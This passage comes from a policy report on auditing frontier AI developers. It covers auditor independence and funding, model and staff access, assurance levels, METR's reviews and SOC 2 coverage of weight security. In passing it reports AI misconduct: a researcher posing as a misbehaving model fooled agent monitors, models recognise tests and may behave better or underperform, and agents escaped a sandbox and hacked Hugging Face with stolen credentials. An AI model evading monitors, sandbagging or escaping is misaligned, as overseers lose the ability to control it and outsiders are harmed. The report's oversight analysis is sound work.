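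*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that credit rating agencies paid by investors may also bias ratings toward what those investors prefer, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this. The theoretical paper *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* finds that errors are larger when the rated firm orders the rating, but that investors order ratings too often. In the same model, competition between agencies lowers their fees and their effort.

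*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings probably distorted the ratings more than who paid for them did. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against highly rated bonds, the bank may want a high rating whether or not it is accurate. This is the most worrying argument for a licensing authority, because requiring a clean audit for a license could have the same effect. The developer, its investors and the customers waiting for its next model would all want the clean report, so changing which of them pays would achieve little.

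Chinese credit ratings show how uninformative a favorable result can become. Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that agencies there had rated 96.1 percent of non-financial corporate issuers AA or higher and are now moving toward charging investors. The high share may partly reflect weak issuers avoiding ratings, since over 63 percent of corporate bond issues in 2024 had none.

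The studies suggest that who pays the auditor matters, but less than the combination of who chooses the auditor, who can dismiss it and who checks its work. The Gujarat reform changed all of these and cut false reports by 80 percent, while studies that isolate payment find a small effect or none. These studies cover different industries, so the comparison is only suggestive. There is also some evidence that outside pressure can improve assessments without a change in who pays. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* finds that issuer-paid agencies had incentives to produce better and faster ratings when tighter regulation threatened their market power.

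### Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI

Today's evaluators rely on a mixture of donations, government money and payments from developers. METR has gone furthest in avoiding developers' money. It is funded by donations and refuses any made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. But developers give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, so METR still depends on developers for something it could not easily buy elsewhere.

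Other groups set different limits on industry funding. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes frontier AI audits, accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers as long as they are not executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of its money and that five AI companies have offered it free model use. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer behind AIUC-1, which would benefit if more developers had to be audited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discloses on its *Support us* page that it did paid model evaluations for xAI in 2025.

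None of this proves bias. AVERI's employee donors, for instance, may well want tougher scrutiny of their employers. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes AVERI's founder, Brundage, describing them as people who "know where the bodies are buried." But an authority could not assume that two evaluators were equally independent just because both were nonprofits.

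Auditing frontier AI is limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but a government institute may not be free to audit a company under another country's law.

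Developers compete with auditors for the same people and often pay much more. Barnes notes that METR has to hire staff who might otherwise work for the companies it assesses. An evaluator that refuses developers' money is more independent but has a harder time matching their salaries. Brundage told Kahn that teams combining accountants, penetration testers, safety researchers and academics could help. Each audit would then need fewer scarce specialists, but someone on the team would still have to understand frontier models well enough to notice what the developer had left out.

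### Why fee caps are hard to meet

Other professions often limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, so that the firm can afford to lose any one of them. Evidence from credit ratings gives some support for this approach. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who found a larger gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

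An auditor that specializes in frontier AI would struggle to keep each client's share of its income within a 10 or 15 percent cap. If its clients all paid equal fees and it had no other income, it would need ten clients to meet the 10 percent cap and seven to meet the 15 percent cap. Even if it audited all six companies in the White House accord, each would provide about 17 percent of its income. A firm with a single $2 million frontier audit would need $18 million of other revenue to meet the 10 percent cap, or about $11 million to meet the 15 percent cap.

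A large accounting firm could easily meet either cap, but it would probably hire a small specialist to do the technical work, and that specialist might earn half its income from the job. A cap that covered only the lead firm would not apply to the specialist, which would have the most influence over the technical findings. A cap that also covered subcontractors might leave nobody eligible. The specialist could find other income by consulting for AI companies, but that would give those companies another way to influence it.

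Brundage and colleagues say the right threshold is unclear and that frontier AI may need a higher one. A regulator could start by capping the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client at, say, 30 percent, require auditors to publish their actual share, and lower the cap as more developers and auditors enter the market. A 30 percent cap would at least exclude firms that get most of their revenue from one client.

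### Changing who chooses the auditor

To compare the main alternatives, suppose there are five qualified auditors. Four of them each pass 20 percent of violators, and one lenient firm passes 60 percent. Developers know which firm is lenient, but the authority does not.

| Arrangement | Share of violators passed |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses freely | 60% |
| Developer chooses but must change auditor every three years | 40% on average |
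| Authority assigns an auditor at random | 28% on average |
| Joint audit by the lenient firm and an assigned one, both of which must sign | 12% if their errors are independent, 20% if the stricter firm's misses are all shared |

Under **assignment**, the authority keeps a list of qualified auditors, removes those with conflicts of interest, draws one at random and sets the terms. A developer could object to a specific conflict but could not reject an auditor for being strict. The main objection is that auditors of frontier AI have different expertise, so a random draw might send experts in biological risk to a developer whose main weakness is computer security. The authority could instead draw only the lead auditor and require that auditor to hire the right specialists. It could also make each assignment last three years to give the team time to learn the developer's systems.

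Assigning auditors also gives officials power that they could misuse. To prevent this, Gujarat uses software to assign auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators choose who audits which plant. India's national rules for environmental audits, issued in August 2025, also require random assignment. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes a provision that lets a government official's findings prevail over the auditor's. An official could use it to ignore an inconvenient audit, although the rules require written reasons and senior approval.

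**Rotation** is easier to introduce because the developer still chooses its auditor. It limits how much an auditor can gain from pleasing one client, and a new auditor may notice what the last one had stopped questioning. Critics object that each change loses the old auditor's knowledge of the developer. An overlap of a few months, with the old auditor handing over its records, would preserve some of it. A worse problem is that the developer can spend three years with a lenient firm, three with another, and then go back to the first. Rotation would be much more useful if the authority picked the replacement.

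In **joint audits**, two firms sign the same report, one chosen by the developer and the other by the authority. Joint audits perform best in the example, but they cost more, reveal the developer's secrets to a second firm and tempt each auditor to rely on the other. They also fail more compliant developers. If each auditor wrongly fails 5 percent of them, and the errors are independent, almost 10 percent will lack a clean joint report. The firms could limit the cost if the second auditor repeated only the most important tests, on the developer's premises and with its own methods. For frontier AI, this may be the most practical way to use a small number of experts, provided that the developer cannot dismiss the second firm.

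### Changing who pays

A **levy-funded pool** would collect money from every large developer, perhaps as a share of revenue, and an independent body would use it to pay auditors at published rates. If developers also could not choose which auditors were paid, an auditor's income would no longer depend on keeping a particular client. The Gujarat experiment tested only part of this idea, because its pool held money raised for the study. In the version the state later adopted, plants pay a fixed amount.

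The levy could be small. According to Kahn, AVERI wanted $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, ten full-time auditors for each of the six accord companies would cost about $28 million a year. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise this from $28 billion of revenue, and the six companies' combined revenue is far higher. Computing costs and higher salaries could raise the cost considerably, but money would still not be the main obstacle.

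The serious objection to the pool is that whoever runs it becomes the auditor's new client. A government that wants a national AI company to succeed might prefer clean reports, and an industry-run body might prefer cheap ones. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing the levy formula into law, giving the pool's directors fixed terms and requiring the pool to publish auditors' fees and results. Guaranteed pay might also make auditors lazy, which is a reason to copy Gujarat's back-checks and accuracy bonuses along with its fixed fee.

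**Payment by insurers** relies on a company that loses money if the auditor is wrong. An insurer would commission an audit before covering a developer, then raise the premium or refuse cover if the findings were bad. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors, but they think the evidence is too thin to endorse any payment model yet.

However, insurers care about the losses they have to pay, and the worst harms from AI might far exceed any policy. If a policy paid at most $1 billion and a stolen model caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 2 percent of the loss. It might also exclude catastrophic risks, or relax its requirements to keep a valuable customer. A law could require minimum cover and prohibit certain exclusions, which would strengthen the insurer's incentive but not fully solve the problem. An insurer's audit would probably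 be more reliable evidence about ordinary failures, such as leaks of customer data, than about catastrophic ones.

Businesses that use AI models could also pay for audits. But each would benefit from an audit that another had bought, so most would wait for someone else to pay. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, identifies this free-riding as one reason investor-paid ratings do not take over the market, even though they are more accurate in his model. A compulsory levy avoids the problem because nobody can wait for others to pay.

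Even if developers neither chose nor paid their auditors, they could still have some influence through access to future models. An assigned auditor paid from a levy might hope to see the developer's next model early for its own research. An authority could reduce this influence by requiring developers to give early access to whichever auditor it assigns, so that a developer could not withhold access next year because of a harsh report this year.

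## Access to models, records and staff

An auditor with clear criteria and no conflict of interest can still pass a noncompliant developer that gives it too little access. Suppose a developer claims, "Our model will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers, and we tested this before release." The auditor needs access to the model to check whether it would help with a break-in, and access to the company's records and staff to check whether the testing happened before release.

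### From the model's answers to its weights

With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can disprove a claim that the model won't give dangerous instructions, since one set of working instructions is enough. Confirming the claim is much harder, because a more skilled attacker might get through even if the model refuses 1,000 of the auditor's requests. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request.

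An auditor with gray-box access also sees some of the model's internals, such as its written reasoning or its logits, the scores from which it picks each next piece of text. Repeated questioning can easily miss a rare harmful answer, but an auditor with the logits could calculate the probability of any answer it thought to check.

White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can retrain a copy of the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or study its internal activity for knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Methods for interpreting that activity are still imprecise, so an auditor with full access may still not fully understand the model.

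Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors versions of a model without its safeguards, to show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. If the public version refuses every question about breaking into computers, testing a version without safeguards would help show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. A thief who copied the weights could strip out the safeguards, so an authority deciding how well a developer must protect its weights would want results from the unguarded version. To decide on public release, it would also need results from the version customers will use.

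### Records and staff

An auditor cannot confirm that a developer tested a model before release by questioning the model, because the claim is about dates. Suppose the release checklist dates the test March 3 and the model went public on March 5, but the server log shows that the test ran on March 9. An auditor who saw only the checklist would accept the developer's claim. Access to the log would expose the breach, and an interview might reveal that an engineer had ticked the box early because everyone expected the model to pass.

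Staff-level access can also show how well a safeguard works in practice. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out. An auditor who read only a description of the monitors would probably have missed both the weakness and the reason current models would struggle to exploit it.

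### What has changed since 2024

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who see only outputs cannot study a system's parts separately and may reach misleading conclusions. They called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results. They suggested that developers could reduce the risk of theft by letting auditors run their own tests on the weights through a controlled interface, without letting them download a copy.

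Since then, outsiders' access to documents and people appears to have grown faster than their access to model internals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other internal material. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which aims to let evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

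According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR now have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The article cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI development hub Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is difficult with embedded evaluators. If METR's conclusion depends on weeks of conversations inside the company, another evaluator cannot easily repeat the work.

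Embedding evaluators in a company may also weaken their independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but those who work for months in its offices, on its equipment and alongside its staff may still become reluctant to criticize their colleagues. An authority could limit this risk by having someone who has never worked at the company review the findings.

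### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. The table lists the four levels with their January 2026 estimates of costs and readiness dates. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring policy gaps | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
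| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; sampled logs; safety documents; staff from several teams | Sloppy practice; selective reporting; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record, process or relevant person | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
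| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Computing hardware and facilities as well, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try to get around the safeguards and ask key staff how the company makes decisions. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They also see the model's reasoning and logits and can switch some filters on and off, so the label "black-box" is a little misleading. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

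At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and compare release checklists and records of decisions with the written policy. They also check that the model they examined is the one the developer has deployed. This is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly confirm that the developer "tested this before release."

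AAL-3 auditors would watch the company's decisions as it made them and use automated monitoring of its models and computing. Someone other than the developer would have to pay them, and an oversight body would receive their unredacted reports. For AAL-4, several independent teams would verify the hardware itself, including by destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China. A licensing authority would rarely need that much assurance, but it might well want AAL-3 for a developer it had caught lying.

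"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's recent evaluations of models before release are roughly at AAL-1, though short for that level. Its longest published engagement, at Anthropic from August to October 2026, had several features of AAL-2: it lasted eleven weeks, and METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. But METR was studying how much AI was speeding up research, so it did not check the company's practices as widely as AAL-2 requires.

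METR also did little work for an AAL-2 audit: its two and a half full-time staff spent only about half a person-year on it. At the $460,000 per person per year that AVERI budgeted for its own staff, that much work would cost roughly $240,000, which is below the estimated range even for AAL-1. METR's actual costs may differ, but a full AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer would probably take several times as much work. Nothing METR has published comes close to AAL-3.

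### What METR saw, and what an authority could do with it

METR published several reviews in 2026 under very different terms. It evaluated the models Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) before their release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case about harm from models that act against the company's intentions. METR's assessment of research acceleration came out of an eleven-week engagement. At OpenAI, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated a hacking incident and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

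| Review | What the reviewers saw | Time | Developer's control over the text | License decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Access to the models through an interface; for Mythos 5.1, also 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | 10 business days of access for each | Anthropic could review and edit it | Whether to allow a release |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal report only | A light review | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and redacted nothing | Whether to renew a license |
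| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence | Whether to allow the next training run |
| OpenAI hacking incident | Work on OpenAI's premises, on events from June 26 to July 13 | Six days in total | OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted | Whether to suspend a license or add conditions |

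The reviews before release came at the right time for a licensing decision but were narrow in scope. For Opus 5.5, METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess whether the model was aligned, so an authority would be wrong to treat the review as general approval.

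Another METR review shows why an authority should read more than the verdict. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a negative response. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

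METR published that review in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already in use, and the decisive evidence had appeared only after the release. The review would have come too late for the original licensing decision, but an authority could have used it when renewing a license. Its criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is probably more useful than its agreement, since the company might make similar mistakes in its next report.

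METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. An authority could still use the range to decide how strictly to set conditions for the next training run.

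### Vetoes and redactions

A developer's right to veto reviews can distort the evidence even if every published review is uncut, because readers see only the reviews the developer allowed. The same problem arises when a developer hires three auditors and shows only the clean report. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed a review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But an authority that relied on such reviews would need to know about every engagement when it began, including any that produced nothing.

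Redaction is easier to manage. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A statement about that dependence takes little work to produce, and it is informative because it varies from one review to another. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A licensing authority could require auditors to state in every report whether their conclusions depend on redacted information.

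Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable reason to keep information from the public, but a much weaker one to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Public readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. A regulator with the full version could have its own experts interpret that evidence, which would be especially valuable where several interpretations are plausible.

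### Models the auditor never sees

A frontier developer usually has many models, some still in development, some for internal use only and some with different safeguards for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may learn little about the others. Suppose a company has eight models, and one lacks a safeguard the others have. An auditor who picked two at random would miss the faulty model 75 percent of the time. If the company picked the two, the auditor might never see it.

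A developer's most capable model may be one the public has never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses an unreleased system called "Model 2" as well as the released Mythos 5. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 could be highly specialized for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. An authority would need to respond quite differently to these possibilities. A license that controlled only public releases would not cover Model 2.

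To find such models, an auditor could compare the company's full list of models with its computing records. If the listed models accounted for only 88 percent of the computing used for training, the auditor would ask about the other 12 percent. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. An authority could at least require a responsible executive to sign the list, so that leaving out a model would be a false statement.

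### Models that recognize a test

Some models can detect, at least sometimes, when they are being tested. A model that does so might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide a capability by performing badly. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary tasks but recognizes 80 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those. An auditor who ran 500 tests would find, on average, two cases of misbehavior instead of ten. The auditor could correct for this by multiplying by five, but only if it knew the 80 percent figure, which is very hard to measure.

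In the August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it agreed that the risk was low. A good test result should therefore persuade an authority less than it would if models could not recognize tests, though the evidence does not show that test results are worthless.

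Deeper access helps somewhat when a model may recognize that it is being tested. An auditor who can read the model's reasoning may find passages about whether the situation is real, though a model could also recognize a test without mentioning it. Records of ordinary use are probably the best complement to testing, because they show what the model did during real work, but rare and dangerous situations may not have come up yet.

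### Why developers restrict access, and what can be done

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. An auditor who also works for a rival could accidentally pass on secrets. Privacy rules can also restrict access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, which is a problem because the field has so few experts.

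For the most sensitive material, auditors can work on the developer's premises or on devices that it issues and monitors. Companies already do something similar before mergers, when a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the contents would create a conflict of interest. However, a developer that monitors the auditor's laptop may learn which files the auditor opened and what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

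A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that shields the data and programs inside it, could in principle let an auditor run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works on a full-sized model, developers will probably prefer to have auditors on site.

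Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the work. An evaluator could partly solve this by giving one experienced reviewer access to every project, although that person would then know several companies' secrets.

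Contracts can address most of the remaining concerns by setting confidentiality duties, liability for breaches and a quick way to settle disputes over access. Without a deadline for settling them, a developer could keep arguing about one document until after the release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An authority could adopt the same rule and assume, for example, that a developer that would not show its test logs had not run the tests.

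### When staff speak to outside evaluators

Auditors also depend on employees feeling free to answer questions, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that freedom can be. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

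Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Korbak said OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally, blaming "the way I communicated with METR," and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and Wang had later asked its IT staff to remove.

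OpenAI disputes this account. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. In a joint letter, the three researchers denied any foul play in their contact with METR and said they worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors' access.

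The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it could not properly disclose because they concerned individual employees. But even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those employees do not know what they are allowed to say.

Employees' fear of speaking up could have a large effect on an audit. Suppose ten employees know about a breach, the auditor interviews all of them, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of mentioning it. The auditor then has an 89 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear cut each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5 percent, the auditor's chance of hearing about it would fall to 40 percent.

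Clear rules would protect both the developer and the auditor better than trust alone. Before an audit begins, the two could agree in writing on what staff may discuss and hand over, and whom staff should ask when unsure. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present. A developer must still be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but an authority could require it to report the dismissal of any employee who had recently dealt with the auditor and to give its reasons in confidence.

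## Security of weights and computing hardware, and what SOC 2 reports cover

If a licensing authority asks a frontier developer whether its model weights are secure, the developer may well respond with a SOC 2 report. A developer with business customers probably has one already, because companies that handle other businesses' data often need one to win contracts. But the report normally covers the service that customers buy, and a developer can keep copies of its weights on systems that have little to do with that service.

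### From management's description to the accountant's opinion

The AICPA established SOC reports in 2011. According to the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), companies were moving more of their computing to outside providers and wanted assurance that those providers' systems were reliable. Accountants had been using standards designed for financial reporting, which did not cover reliability more broadly.

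Suppose a developer sells a chat model to businesses. A SOC 2 examination would go roughly as follows:

1. Managers describe the system, including its software, staff, procedures and boundaries.
2. They choose which of the five Trust Services categories apply. Security is compulsory. Availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional and depend on what the company has promised its customers.
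3. They assert in writing that the description meets the AICPA's description criteria and that the controls give reasonable assurance that the company keeps its commitments.
4. An accountant tests the controls, usually on samples, and records any exceptions.
5. The accountant gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

Those steps produce a Type 2 report, which covers how controls operated over a period. A Type 1 report covers only whether they were suitably designed on a given date. For example, the developer might have a rule that anyone who leaves the company loses access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check whether the rule was sensible and in place on June 30. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might check 25 of the 140 people who left between January and June and find that one kept access for nine days.

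The accountant would list that case as an exception but could still give a clean opinion, perhaps because nobody had used the account. A licensing authority should give a Type 1 report very little weight, because the accountant has not tested whether anyone follows the rules.

SOC 2 currently has 61 criteria, 33 of them in the Security category, according to Fitzgerald's *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Companies design their own controls, and the auditor judges whether those controls meet the criteria. Each criterion comes with "points of focus," characteristics an auditor may consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every one.

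Suppliers can also be left out of the tests. If the developer "carves out" its cloud provider, the report describes the provider's role but the accountant does not test the provider's controls. Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests them too. A report may also assume that customers have certain controls of their own, such as closing the accounts of former employees. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, drawing on a 2024 benchmark study, gives an average of 8.9 such controls per SOC 2 report.

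The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to specified readers who understand the system and the service. The public may see only a badge on a website or a SOC 3 report, a general-use version that companies can use for marketing. A licensing authority could probably qualify as a specified reader, and it should insist on the full SOC 2 report, which lists the exceptions the auditor found.

### Reading a scope statement line by line

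State of AI, an online reference wiki, cites OpenAI's trust portal for a Type 2 report covering January 1 to June 30, 2025. OpenAI has probably obtained newer reports since. Suppose a developer advertised a report on the same six months with this invented statement:

> SOC 2 Type 2, January 1 to June 30. Security and Confidentiality. Business chat service and programming interface. Cloud hosting carved out.

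The dates show that the accountant tested the controls in operation. They also mean that the report does not cover a training cluster opened in July, even if the developer shows the report to an authority in December.

The confidentiality category in a SOC 2 report applies to information that the company has designated as confidential. For an AI developer, that may include only customers' documents and not the model weights, even though the weights are among its most valuable secrets.

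The description of the system matters most. The chat service can't run without a copy of the weights, so the accountant should have looked at some controls around that copy. The developer's research clusters, half-trained models and internal-only models would be outside the system unless managers had included them. The last line excludes the building and the physical servers, which the cloud provider controls.

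| What the authority cares about | Does the statement reach it? | What the authority could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Probably the copies that serve customers | A list of every place that holds weights, included in the system description |
| Training clusters | Probably not | Each cluster named in the description |
| Insider access | Staff who run the product, but perhaps not researchers | Tests of researchers' permissions and exports |
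| Internal models | Not unless they run on the product's systems | The full list of models, with the location of each |

Even a broader scope might not be enough, because the accountant's opinion concerns the company's service commitments and system requirements. A developer typically promises its business customers that it will protect their data and keep the service running. If it has promised them nothing about the weights, a thief could copy the model without the developer breaking any commitment the report covers.

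### How a secure product can coexist with exposed weights

Suppose the developer keeps one copy of its best model on the servers that run its chat service. Only eight engineers can access those servers, and every change needs approval. Researchers use 12 more copies on three clusters, where 300 people can read the files because strict approvals would slow down experiments. Customers' conversations never reach those clusters, so an accountant could properly give the chat service a clean SOC 2 report without covering them. A thief would target the research copies because they are easier to access.

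The developer has commercial reasons to secure the product before the weights. Customers would notice a leak of their own documents, and many would leave. If someone stole the weights, the service would keep working, and the people most at risk might be strangers whom the thief later used the model to attack. The theft would also hurt the developer, since a rival could use its work, but the developer would not bear most of the harm to the public.

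Research systems can also be dangerous without any theft. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a testing environment, which a report on a customer product could easily leave out. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even if a developer never deploys a model externally. They list theft of AI models and theft of user data as information-security risks that auditors should cover.

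### What the 2027 criteria would change

The current criteria date from 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022, and contain nothing specific to AI. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a replacement. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. The list does not include theft of weights, although general criteria on access would still apply to any weights within the system.

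Fitzgerald's more detailed account describes a shorter set of 50 criteria. One analysis that Fitzgerald cites found AI language in 17 of them. Some of the changes would help with weights indirectly:

- Change management would grow from one criterion to three. A developer that put models into service without approval would find it harder to pass.
- A new criterion in the Confidentiality category would cover the disposal of data, which could include old drives that held weights.
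- Auditors would look at how a company evaluates outside components, including AI models, plugins and programming interfaces.

None of the AI points of focus would be mandatory, and the AICPA is still developing guidance on applying the criteria to AI components. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for management's description of the system. This consultation may matter more for weights, because the description determines what the accountant examines. Anyone who wants developers to disclose where they keep weights could propose that in the consultation.

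The AICPA is taking comments on the main draft until January 15, 2027. If it adopts the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027, one day before the Illinois audit duty starts. Many SOC 2 reports that Illinois auditors see in 2028 will therefore still use the 2017 criteria.

Accountants can already add other criteria to the standard ones, in what practitioners call a SOC 2+ report, so an authority doesn't have to wait for the AICPA. The authority could require each developer to define a second system covering every place that holds weights, and to commit to specific protections for it. Accountants would then test those protections with methods they already use. This would probably be cheaper than creating a new kind of audit, though the accountants would need help from specialists in securing computing clusters. AIUC-1 would not be a substitute,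 since its sponsors present it as a review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### How reliable SOC 2 reports are

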